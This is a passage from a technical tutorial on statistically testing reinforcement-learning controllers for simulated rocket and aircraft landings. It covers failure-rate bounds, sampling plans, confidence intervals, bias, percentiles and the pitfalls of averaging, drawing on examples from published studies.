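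Averaging the miss distance over successful landings only can make a better policy look worse. Suppose policy A lands 90 of 100 rockets 4 units from the centre and misses the pad with the other ten. Policy B does the same with the first 90 but also lands the other ten on the pad, 14 units from the centre. The average miss among successes is 4 units for A and 5 for B, so B appears less accurate although it did at least as well in every episode. Similarly, worse weather can make a policy look more accurate, because its poorest landings become failures and drop out of the average.

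A report can avoid this by giving the same statistics for all touchdowns and listing timeouts separately. The disturbance-free study averages over all 100,000 episodes. For the tilt bounds, however, it was right to use figures on successes, because adding a condition can't turn a failed episode into a success.

### Empty tanks

Average fuel use can be misleading when it covers only successful episodes. In the weather study, the successful rockets used 168.93 of their 1,000 units on average, and 95% of them used less than 227, which suggests a large reserve. These figures leave out all 263 episodes that ended with an empty tank, because 232 of those were crashes and 31 were timeouts.

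Averaging over all episodes would barely help, because the 263 empty tanks make up only 0.26% of the batch and would raise mean fuel use by only about two units. Counting the empty tanks is much more informative and shows that they account for about 8% of all failures.

These were also unusually long flights. With the engine firing continuously and both steering controls held, the rocket burns 17 units per second, so it needs at least 59 seconds to empty the tank, more than twice as long as an average successful flight. Chowdhury and Joshi say the counts are consistent with severe disturbances causing long or unrecoverable flights, but don't claim to have shown the cause. A rocket might run out of fuel while still correcting for wind on a course that would have worked with more, or it might have lost control long before. To distinguish these cases, a tester would need to log when the fuel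 ran out and where the rocket was then.

Requiring at least 100 units of fuel at touchdown would also catch landings that nearly ran out. By Cantelli's inequality, the published mean and standard deviation imply that at most 0.43% of the successes, or about 410 landings, used more than 900 units. The real number may well be zero, but it can't be determined from those two figures.

### What happens before touchdown

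Two flights can end in the same state even if one of them passed over a crowd, came in just above a hillside or required more thrust than the engine can produce. The landing studies place very few conditions on the path. A rocket fails if it leaves the simulated workspace or runs out of time, but its path is otherwise unrestricted.

In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, Sayyed and Sinha (2026) combined a trained policy with a conventional feedback law that activates when the attitude error grows too large. They tested the combination on a simulated F-18 in 1,000 flights with random starting conditions. Some flights began with the aircraft rolling at up to 120 degrees per second. The controller had to bring the angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air) to 20 degrees, and the sideslip and bank angles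 to zero.

Angle of attack mostly ended within 0.5 degrees of the target, against a tolerance of 2 degrees, and the average final errors in sideslip and bank were 0.02 degrees or less. However, flights that began far from equilibrium went through larger swings in sideslip and bank along the way. A real aircraft could exceed a structural limit during such a swing and still pass a test based only on final errors.

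The plots of these flights don't show the largest swings either. Sayyed and Sinha draw a band from the 5th to the 95th percentile at each moment and describe it as capturing the most extreme starts. With 1,000 flights, this band leaves out the 50 highest and 50 lowest values at each moment, which are the ones most likely to exceed a limit. The largest sideslip in each flight would be more useful.

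The final errors also leave out airspeed and flight-path angle, which the controller doesn't regulate, and altitude. An aircraft that would have hit the ground before recovering its attitude would still score well. In a separate comparison of spin recoveries, the trained policy on its own reached the target angle of attack fastest, but its commands to the control surfaces switched rapidly back and forth. The final attitude would not show the resulting wear on the actuators. Adding the feedback law greatly reduced the switching.

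In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) check limits during the episode. In one of their two test problems, a 55-tonne rocket descends from 3,000 m in 20 seconds, and the controller updates the thrust every half second. They compute a fuel-efficient path in advance and train a policy to correct deviations from it. The thrust requirement is a chance constraint, meaning it must hold with a stated probability. At each of the 40 time steps, at least 95% of the simulated flights must stay within the engine's maximum thrust. The controller met this requirement in a test of 100,000 flights.

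This does not mean that 95% of the flights stayed within the limit throughout. If the same 5% exceeded it every time, the other 95% would never do so. If different flights exceeded it at each step, every flight could break the limit at some point. With 40 independent steps and a 5% chance at each, about 87% of flights would break it at least once:

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87.$$

The real share is probably much smaller, since successive steps aren't independent and thrust approaches the maximum only during the final braking. But a step-by-step check can't determine it. The share matters because the control law, as Chaudhary and colleagues write it, doesn't cap the command, so a flight that exceeds the limit would land using thrust the engine can't produce.

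Chaudhary and colleagues' limit on the approach angle is weaker still, because it applies only to the average path. That path must stay inside a cone that widens upwards from the landing site, at up to 70 degrees from vertical. At a height of 10 m, the cone extends about 27 m to each side. If one flight is 50 m to the left at that height and another is 50 m to the right, both are outside the cone, but their average is in the middle. The researchers chose this relaxation to avoid constraining individual flights too tightly, and they describe the limit as a constraint on the nominal descent, not as a guarantee of terrain clearance.

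Ending the simulation at a fixed time causes a further problem. Each descent lasts exactly 20 seconds, and with random disturbances the final height varied with a standard deviation of 0.85 m around a mean close to zero. Some flights must therefore have ended below ground level. Suppose a rocket comes to rest 0.85 m below the surface while braking at full thrust, which slows it by about 17.7 m/s every second. It must have crossed the surface at

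$$\sqrt{2 \times 17.7 \times 0.85} \approx 5.5 \text{ m/s},$$

although its recorded final speed is zero. A landing test should therefore take the terminal state at first contact with the ground.

Limits along the path can become ordinary pass conditions if the simulator records the worst value in each flight. For a thrust limit, this is the largest amount by which the command exceeded the available thrust at any step:

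$$z_i = \max_k \left(T_{i,k} - T_{\max}\right).$$

Flight $i$ passes if $z_i \le 0$, and this condition is multiplied with the others to define success. The general method of Chaudhary and colleagues allows constraints like this one that are computed from a whole flight. The same kind of condition works for the steepest approach angle, the smallest clearance from an obstacle or the largest sideslip. But the simulator has to check often enough to catch the worst moment. The rocket in their example starts at 260 m/s, so with checks every half second it travels 130 m between the first two.

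## How many episodes, and what a count of failures proves

The number of failures and the number of episodes in a test batch put an upper limit on how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### Bounding the failure rate

If the episodes are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the number of failures $K$ in $N$ episodes follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

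The factor $p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$ is the probability of one particular sequence containing $k$ failures, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such sequences. The tester knows $k$ and $N$ and wants to estimate $p$. The natural estimate is $k/N$, the value of $p$ that makes the observed count most probable, but the true rate could easily be higher.

In *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, Hanson and Beard give the example of 2,000 widgets, five of which fail a stress test. The observed failure rate is 0.25%. If the true rate were 0.28%, about half of such tests would still produce five failures or fewer. If it were 0.463%, only 10% would, so 0.463% is the upper bound on the true rate at 90% confidence.

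In general, the upper bound $p_U$ is the failure rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a small chosen probability $\beta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j} p_U^j (1-p_U)^{N-j} = \beta.$$

If a tester always uses this rule, the bound will be below the true failure rate in at most a fraction $\beta$ of tests. Setting $\beta = 0.05$ gives a 95% confidence bound.

If no episode fails, only the first term remains, and $(1-p_U)^N = \beta$. Solving for $N$ gives the number of clean episodes needed to support a limit $p$:

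$$N = \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is nearly $-3$, so the 95% upper bound after $N$ clean episodes is about $3/N$. The 3 becomes about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 10.5 for five.

By this calculation, a test of 80 episodes, the number in Wang's Monte Carlo test of a lunar lander, would allow a failure rate of up to 3.7% even with no failures. One of Fabisch and colleagues' re-entry networks succeeded in all 100 test contexts, which allows a failure rate of up to 3.0% if the contexts were independent draws. The other two networks of that type failed once and twice, but this is no reason to prefer the first, because a controller that fails 2% of the time would get through 100 contexts without a failure in 13% of tests.

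Furfaro, Scorsoglio and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Generalized ZEM-ZEV Feedback Guidance for Planetary Landing*, ran 1,000 trials of a simulated Mars lander. Their guidance law calculates how far the lander would end up from its target position and velocity if its engines did not fire again. It multiplies these two errors, the zero-effort miss (ZEM) and zero-effort velocity (ZEV), by adjustable gains to get the commanded acceleration. Reinforcement learning sets the gains. The lander must stay above ground that slopes up at 4 degrees outside a small flat area around the target.

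Each of the 1,000 trials began at an altitude of 1,500 m, with the two horizontal coordinates varying by up to 500 m either way and each velocity component by up to 5 m/s, as in training. The lander never violated the slope constraint, and its final speed stayed below 5 cm/s. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.30%. A policy that violated the slope constraint once in 500 flights on average would still have a 13.5% chance of passing all 1,000 trials without a violation.

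Furfaro and colleagues' stability analysis of their guidance law covers whether the lander reaches its target, not whether it clears the ground on the way. In their examples, the classical version with fixed gains reached the target but violated the slope constraint. The evidence that the learned version avoids the slope therefore comes from the simulations.

### Accepting a bad policy or rejecting a good one

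A requirement usually sets a maximum failure rate. To decide whether a policy meets it, the tester uses a sampling plan, which fixes the number of episodes and the largest number of failures allowed. Consumer risk is the chance that a policy passes even though its failure rate exceeds the limit. Producer risk is the chance that the plan rejects a policy that is good enough.

Hanson and Beard work through a limit of 0.27%, the share of a Gaussian distribution that lies more than three standard deviations from its mean. At 10% consumer risk, the formula for clean episodes gives

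$$N = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1 - 0.0027)} \approx 852.$$

A plan that allows two failures needs 1,970 episodes. Two failures in 1,970 episodes is a rate of only 0.10%, so the observed failure rate has to be well below the limit for the policy to pass.

All the plans below have the same consumer risk, but their chances of accepting a good policy differ widely. The plans come from Hanson and Beard, and the last two columns follow from the binomial formula.

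| Episodes | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.27% | At 0.135% | At 0.027% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 852 | 0 | 10% | 32% | 79% |
| 1,440 | 1 | 10% | 42% | 94% |
| 1,970 | 2 | 10% | 50% | 98% |
| 2,473 | 3 | 10% | 57% | 99.5% |

With 852 episodes and no failures allowed, a policy with a tenth of the permitted failure rate still fails the test about one time in five. Larger batches reject good policies less often. For a policy with a true failure rate of 0.20%, Hanson and Beard put the chance of rejection at around 75% with 2,000 episodes and two failures allowed, 25% with 20,000 episodes and 44 failures allowed, and essentially zero with 200,000 episodes and 509 failures allowed. They also show how to plan a test that limits both the risk of passing a bad policy and the risk of rejecting a good one. A test with 7,579 episodes and up to 13 failures allowed has a 10% chance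 of passing a policy with a true failure rate of 0.25% and a 10% chance of rejecting one at 0.125%.

Hanson and Beard describe 10% consumer risk as equivalent to 90% confidence that the requirement is met if the analysis indicates that it is. The probability that an accepted policy is good also depends on how common good policies were before the test, though it is easy to misread the 90% as that probability. Suppose a team tests 100 policies with the 852-episode plan. Ninety have a failure rate just above 0.27%, and ten never fail. About nine of the bad policies will pass along with the ten good ones, so nearly half of the accepted policies will violate the requirement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) distinguishes these two meanings of "confidence", the classical and the Bayesian, and notes that people base decisions on either.

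The tester also has to fix the plan before seeing any results. Suppose a tester runs 852 episodes, sees a failure, and extends the batch to 1,440, hoping for no more than one failure in total. After a second failure, the tester extends it again to 1,970, hoping for no more than two. Each plan on its own has a consumer risk of 10%, but a policy with a failure rate of 0.27% now has three chances to pass, and passes about 18% of the time. Testers can design plans with several stopping points, but each stage then needs a stricter limit.

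### The error bars in the landing studies

In the disturbance-free landing study, 20 of 100,000 episodes failed. The textbook interval for a proportion is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but this interval works poorly when failures are rare. If no episodes fail, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of $p$ instead of from the estimate. It contains every $p$ for which

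$$|\hat p - p| \le z \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where $\hat p = k/N$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}.$$

For 20 failures in 100,000 episodes, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0.013% to 0.031%, and the exact binomial interval is 0.012% to 0.031%. Chowdhury and Joshi report the Wilson interval as a success rate of 99.97% to 99.99%. This is correct after rounding, but it makes the failure rate look more precisely known than it is, because the upper end of the failure interval is 2.4 times the lower end.

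The precision depends mostly on how many failures occur. When failures are rare, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 22% for the 20 failures here and 1.7% for the 3,344 in the weather study. To estimate the failure rate to within 10% of its value at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 384 failures, which would take about 1.9 million episodes for the disturbance-free policy.

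The study's results table also gives the success rate as "0.99980 ± 0.01414". Taken as an error bar on the rate, this would run from 98.6% to 101.4%, which is impossible. The second number is the standard deviation of single outcomes. For scores of 1 and 0, it equals

$$\sqrt{0.9998 \times 0.0002} \approx 0.01414.$$

The uncertainty of the average is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or about 316, which gives 0.000045. Running a million episodes would leave the standard deviation almost unchanged and reduce the uncertainty of the average by a factor of about three. Chowdhury and Joshi correctly label the column as mean and standard deviation. That notation suits quantities such as miss distance, where the spread between landings matters in itself, but it adds nothing to a success rate, because the rate already determines the spread.

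The older policy used for comparison has two published success rates. Its original paper reported 84 successes in 100 episodes, and the new test gives 68.31% over 100,000. The Wilson interval for 84 out of 100 is about 76% to 90%, well above the new figure. If the true rate in the original test had been 68.31%, the chance of at least 84 successes would have been about 0.03%. Even the best of 20 batches of 100 episodes would reach 84 successes less than 1% of the time.

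Sampling error alone therefore can't explain the drop. Something else about the tests must have differed, such as the starting states, the pass conditions or the way the policy picked its commands. A confidence interval can't identify the cause, so finding it requires comparing the two set-ups.

### One failure in a million

Stricter limits on the failure rate require many more episodes. To support a claim that the rate is at most one in a million, at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3 million episodes without a failure. A limit of one in a billion requires about 3 billion. If a failure occurs, the required number goes up.

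Limits this low can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft fail less than once in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one such system each would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such systems in real time. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

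Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with a Bayesian calculation, which gives the unknown failure rate a probability distribution and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the rate and watches a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is then

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

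At $t = t_0$ this probability is one half, so a system must run for a billion hours without failure before we can give it even odds of running another billion without failure. By the same reasoning, Furfaro and colleagues' 1,000 trials without a failure give roughly even odds that another 1,000 would also have none.

Simulation weakens the argument that testing would take too long. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing faster than real time could work for systems that receive inputs slowly. They ruled it out for flight control, where software handles ten or more inputs per second, typically uses the computer's full capacity, and produces answers that may take longer to check than to compute. A simple landing simulator avoids most of these problems because the network is small and checking a touchdown takes a few comparisons. Three billion episodes of 49 seconds add up to about 4,700 years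 of flight, but 1,000 processors would finish in under two days if each ran the simulator 1,000 times faster than real time.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software and the procedure for judging each outcome can be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can support, of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can afford.

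Doubts about the simulator matter a great deal when a test is meant to demonstrate a crash probability as low as one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out an effect that would make the real rocket crash once in 1,000 landings. This possibility alone adds one in 100,000 to the probability of a crash, which is 10,000 times the target. Running more episodes in the same simulator would not reduce this added risk.

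According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Bringing in earlier evidence

A tester who already has good reason to trust a policy needs fewer failure-free episodes. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applies to self-driving cars, lets the tester express that trust without inventing a full probability distribution for the failure rate. The tester states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then finds the distribution that fits this belief and leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test.

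Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ before the test that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger value $p$. In the worst case, the favourable share of belief all sits at exactly $\varepsilon$, where a clean test is least likely. The rest sits just above $p$, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as possible. After $N$ clean episodes, the confidence in the claim is at least

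$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^N + (1-\theta)(1-p)^N}.$$

Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a controller fails in at most one in a million episodes, and already has some confidence that the rate is at most one in ten million. If that earlier confidence is 80%, the assessor needs about 1.7 million episodes without a failure, and if it is 90%, about 0.8 million. If it is 95%, the assessor needs none, because they were confident enough before the test.

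*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that fairly high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount. The arithmetic in both is right, but prior confidence in a newly trained neural network is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered the argument that a product deserves trust because its development method has always succeeded. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees $n$ successes in $n$ projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successful training runs, that is about 92%, which falls short of the 95% needed to skip the test. Each of those ten successes would also need its own evidence that the network reached the required failure rate.

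Retraining a policy after a failure also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If Chowdhury and Joshi retrained their disturbance-free policy on its 20 failing starts, they couldn't subtract 20 from the count, because the new weights might fail elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software repairs, where a bad fix can do unlimited harm and only a long run without failures gives confidence in it. Repeated repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In one command and control system they examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

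*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods for reusing some of the evidence gathered before a change, for example by assuming that the change was an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator deploys vehicles in stages to limit the early risk and uses the growing record of safe operation to justify the next stage. The operator still needs evidence but can collect some of it in service, where errors in the simulator no longer matter.

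### What every interval assumes

All these bounds assume that episodes are independent and have the same failure probability. This holds if the simulator resets completely and uses a new seed each time, but not in a test with two loops, because all flights of one simulated vehicle share its errors. In the earlier weak-engine example, with 200 vehicles flying 500 times each, treating the 100,000 flights as independent gives a standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the overall failure rate. The correct value is about 0.60 percentage points, because the result depends mainly on how many of the 200 vehicles have weak engines. The 100,000 flights therefore estimate the overall rate only as precisely as 433 independent flights would.

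Tests of real equipment can also be correlated if one run affects the next, for instance because parts wear or software keeps its memory between runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed.

The count also has to be right. If the landing check counts 20 failures in 100,000 episodes but wrongly passes ten other crashes, it misses a third of the failures. A tester can guard against this by running the check on touchdowns whose correct results are known, including some just inside and just outside each limit, and by replaying a sample of the episodes that passed.

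Finally, the interval, like the failure rate itself, applies only to $D$. Suppose real flights follow another distribution, $D'$, in which no set of conditions is more than $c$ times as probable as under $D$. The new failure rate $p'$ is the probability of the failing set $F$ under $D'$, so

$$p' = D'(F) \le c\,D(F) = c\,p.$$

If real flights all begin in a part of the training range that has probability 0.1 under $D$, and are distributed within it as in training, then $c = 10$ and the disturbance-free study's upper limit rises from 0.031% to 0.31%. If some flights begin where $D$ has zero probability, no finite $c$ exists, and the test puts no limit on how often those flights fail.

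## Reading miss distance, touchdown speed and fuel: averages, percentiles and extremes

A failure count records a landing 15.9 units from the pad centre the same way as one in the middle. The measured values contain more information, and most reports summarise them with a mean and a standard deviation. These describe typical landings rather than the unusual ones in which most failures occur.

### What a mean and standard deviation say about a limit

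In the disturbance-free study, Chowdhury and Joshi report an average miss distance of 7.07 units with a standard deviation of 1.99. The limit of 16 is then

$$\frac{16 - 7.067}{1.989} \approx 4.49$$

standard deviations above the mean. If miss distances followed a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve), about 0.4 landings in 100,000 would be that far out. The actual number was 20, around 50 times as many.

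For downward speed, the same calculation predicts too many violations rather than too few. The limit is 3.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a normal distribution predicts about 80 violations, but there were none.

| | Miss distance | Downward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.067 | 0.1057 |
| Standard deviation | 1.989 | 0.0141 |
| Limit | 16 | 0.15 |
| Violations in 100,000 if normal | 0.4 | 80 |
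| Most violations that any distribution allows | 4,700 | 9,100 |
| Violations observed | 20 | 0 |

The row for any distribution comes from Cantelli's inequality, which gives the strongest guarantee possible from the mean and standard deviation alone. A reader with only those two numbers could not have ruled out a miss rate of 4.7%.

Running more episodes makes the average miss more precise, but readers can still learn almost nothing about the tail from it. The 100,000 episodes give the average to within about 0.01 units. If all 20 failed rockets had come down 100 units from the pad centre, they would have raised it by only 0.02 units.

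Chowdhury and Joshi also report that the mean miss distance was 44% of its limit and the mean downward speed was 70% of its limit. Every failure was a miss, even though the mean speed was closer to its limit. These percentages don't reflect the spread or shape of the distributions.

Percentiles can give some warning of a long tail. In the weather study, Chowdhury and Joshi report that successful rockets used a median of 159.2 units of fuel, with a 95th percentile of 226.5, about 67 units above the median. In a normal distribution with the published standard deviation of 47.8, the 95th percentile would be about 79 units above the median. The standard deviation is therefore too large to be explained by the bulk of the flights, probably because a few burned far more fuel than the rest. Flight duration shows the same pattern.

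### A constant offset

The average miss distance can be the same whether a rocket's landings scatter around the pad centre or always fall on one side of it. To distinguish the two, a tester needs the average signed offset along each horizontal axis. A consistent offset is called bias, and the scatter around it is called spread.

In the disturbance-free study, the average touchdown position was 3.75 units from the centre along one axis and 5.62 along the other. Chowdhury and Joshi label the initial offsets in the same table as absolute values but not the final ones, so the final ones are presumably signed. (If they were absolute values from landings spread evenly around the pad, the two averages should be nearly equal.) The average touchdown point is then

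$$\sqrt{3.75^2 + 5.62^2} \approx 6.8 \text{ units}$$

from the pad centre. The mean squared miss distance splits exactly into a bias term and two spread terms:

$$\underbrace{53.9}_{\text{mean squared miss}} = \underbrace{45.7}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{4.0 + 4.3}_{\text{spread in } x \text{ and } y}.$$

Bias therefore makes up about 85% of the total. With the same scatter but no bias, the average miss would be around 2.5 units instead of 7.07.

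The reward did little to discourage the offset, because the touchdown bonus is the same anywhere on the pad. An engineer could probably correct it without retraining by shifting the pad coordinates that the policy receives. The policy receives its position relative to the pad, and without weather the simulated physics is the same everywhere, so the landings should shift by the same amount. The result would be a new controller that needs its own test batch. Reducing the spread would be harder and would probably require more training.

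Removing the bias might not remove the 20 failures. If the offsets along each axis were independent and normal, with the published means and standard deviations, fewer than one landing in 100,000 would miss the pad. Bias and ordinary scatter therefore don't explain the failures, and something probably went differently on those flights. Their touchdown positions would help to show what happened. If the bias were removed, a rocket that had come down at 17 units on the side of the offset would land on the pad, but one that had come down 100 units away would still miss.

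A small spread can also hide a bias. In their second test problem, a transfer to Mars, Chaudhary and colleagues point out that a tighter cloud of arrival positions can still be shifted away from the target. The 147,010 km they report as the bias is the average distance from the target, which would be above zero even for a perfectly centred cloud. There probably is a real bias, however, because the 95th percentile of distance is only 1.5 times the average, and for a centred normal cloud in three dimensions it would be at least 1.75 times. The worst arrival was 397,280 km from the target, still within the required 577,000 km.

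### Good averages with unsafe extremes

An early experiment with trained landers shows that an average can mislead badly. Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2019), in *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, simulated Mars landings. In half the episodes, an engine failure at the start cut the lander's maximum vertical thrust by a factor of 1.5 and its maximum thrust along one horizontal axis by a factor of 2.5. As in their 2018 study, a good landing had to be within 5 m of the target and slower than 2 m/s.

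The researchers compared a classical guidance law, a policy that used only its current observation, and three policies with a memory of earlier observations. Memory can help because earlier observations can show that the lander is accelerating less than expected, which suggests a weak engine. When adjusting the memory, training could look back over 1, 20 or 60 time steps of 0.2 seconds each, depending on the policy. Each controller flew 10,000 test episodes.

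| Controller | Mean miss (m) | Largest miss (m) | Mean speed (m/s) | SD of speed | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical guidance | 144.9 | 1,322.9 | 19.51 | 19.90 | 63.13 |
| No memory | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 4.76 |
| Memory, 1 step | 0.9 | 511.2 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 42.88 |
| Memory, 20 steps | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 1.15 |
| Memory, 60 steps | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.16 |

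The one-step policy has the lowest average touchdown speed of the five, but in one episode it hit the ground at 42.88 m/s, or about 154 km/h. Its average miss was 0.9 m, although one lander came down half a kilometre away. That landing added only 0.05 m to the average but accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance. The remaining variance is large enough that at least one other lander must have missed by more than 5 m. Gaudet and colleagues don't give the number of failures, and it can't be recovered from the mean, standard deviation and maximum.

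Gaudet and colleagues read these results correctly, calling the one-step policy acceptable on average but with worse outliers than the policy without memory. In a later experiment, the landers navigated by simulated radar, and the policy trained over 20 steps had an average miss of 0.3 m and a largest miss of 116 m. Because there were so many large outliers, Gaudet and colleagues suggested comparing the network designs by their averages. An average over 10,000 episodes is much more stable than a single worst case, and their fast radar model made large errors near the ground, so this is a reasonable way to choose a design to develop further, though it would be a poor way to decide whether a lander is safe.

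Means and maxima can also rank controllers differently. *Method for Constrained Computational Guidance and Control with Application to Hypersonic Entry* (2026) reports a test of a guidance method with and without a penalty on slow oscillations in altitude and speed. Adding the penalty raised the mean error in final altitude from 7.9 to 8.5 m but reduced the largest error from 91.8 to 54.1 m. Each maximum comes from a single simulated flight, so the lower maximum alone is weak evidence that the penalty reduces extreme errors.

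The maximum also tends to grow with the number of runs. For a normal distribution, the largest of 100 results is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100,000 is about 4.4 above it. A policy tested 100,000 times can therefore appear to have a worse extreme than an identical policy tested 100 times.

### Bounding a percentile without assuming a shape

An order statistic is the value at a given rank when the results are sorted. Engineers can use the largest results to calculate a bound that accounts for the size of the batch. The binomial bound shows how many episodes might exceed a given limit. Order statistics instead give a limit that would cover a chosen share of episodes, which is useful in design, for instance when an engineer needs to know what touchdown speed the legs must survive.

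Suppose the engineer wants a speed that covers 99.865% of landings, which for a normal distribution means everything up to three standard deviations above the mean. Call the true value $x_q$, with $q = 0.99865$. Each independent landing has probability $q$ of being slower than $x_q$. The fastest of $N$ landings is slower than $x_q$ only if all of them are, so

$$P(\text{largest} < x_q) = q^N.$$

The probability that $N = 1{,}705$ independent landings all have touchdown speeds below the 99.865th percentile is $0.99865^{1705}$, or about 10%. The fastest of the 1,705 landings is therefore an upper bound on that percentile with 90% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution.

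The largest value can be an outlier, so an engineer may prefer to run a larger batch and use a lower-ranked value as the bound. The value with $k$ results above it is too low a bound if at most $k$ results exceed $x_q$. The binomial sum for counting failures gives the probability that this happens, with "exceeds $x_q$" in place of "fails". Hanson and Beard find that the same 90% confidence requires 2,880 runs if the bound is the second largest value and 3,941 if it is the third largest. They interpolate for batch sizes in between. With 2,000 runs, the bound is about three quarters of the way from the second largest value to the largest.

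Larger batches also make the bound less conservative. The largest of 1,705 results has a 10% chance of exceeding the 99.994th percentile, in which case the engineer would design for a much rarer landing than required. The second largest of 2,880 results has a 10% chance of exceeding the 99.981st percentile.

Hanson and Beard warn against relying on a spreadsheet's percentile function. With 2,000 runs, it puts the 99.865th percentile between the third and fourth largest values. The third largest is below the true percentile in about 49% of batches and the fourth largest in about 71%, so a value between them is too low more often than not. For a design limit, even a 50% chance of being too low is unacceptable. The problem shrinks as the batch grows. With 100,000 runs, the plain estimate is roughly the 135th largest value and the 90% bound is the 120th largest, which are usually close together.

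Small batches can't give reliable estimates of high percentiles. If a tester records one error from each of 100 flights, only about two results are above the 98th percentile, so one unusual flight can change the estimate a lot. The largest of the 100 errors is an upper bound on the true 98th percentile with only 87% confidence, and reaching 90% confidence takes 114 flights. Fabisch and colleagues calculate their 98th percentiles from errors throughout 100 re-entry flights, which gives many more values. But errors at successive moments of a flight are closely related, so a few bad flights could still determine the result.

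In Gaudet and colleagues' best results, the 20-step policy never touched down faster than 1.15 m/s in 10,000 landings. By the same reasoning, this gives 95% confidence that at least 99.97% of landings under the same conditions would be no faster.

### Fitting a distribution

Order statistics use only the rank of a few extreme values in the batch. If the tester knows the shape of the distribution, every result helps locate the tail, and a much smaller batch may be enough.

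NASA has studied this approach, called acceptance sampling by variables, in detail. Johnson and White (2012), in *Probabilistic Requirements (Partial) Verification Methods Best Practices Improvement*, compared sampling plans that should accept a system with a 0.1% failure rate at least 80% of the time and one with a 0.5% failure rate at most 10% of the time. Counting failures requires 777 runs with no more than one failure. If the results are normal, 88 runs are enough. For an upper limit $L$, the system passes if

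$$\frac{L - \bar{x}}{s} \ge 2.886,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 88 results. When Johnson and White simulated this test 100,000 times with normal data, it worked almost as designed, accepting the bad system 10.9% of the time.

The savings in runs depend on the shape of the distribution. If the results follow an exponential distribution and the requirement is a lower limit, the formula requires only two runs. But, as Johnson and White point out, two runs are too few to establish that the distribution is exponential. For some strongly skewed distributions, the fitted plans needed 1,960 and 4,368 runs, more than counting failures would require.

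The test can be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong distribution. Johnson and White applied the normal plan, with a lower limit, to data from an inverse Gaussian distribution, which was slightly skewed. The plan rejected the good system 74% of the time, when the target was 20%. This error was conservative because the distribution's lower tail was thinner than a normal one. Its upper tail is thicker than normal, so with an upper limit the plan would accept the bad system more than half the time. Miss distance, touchdown speed and tilt all have upper limits, and all can have long upper tails.

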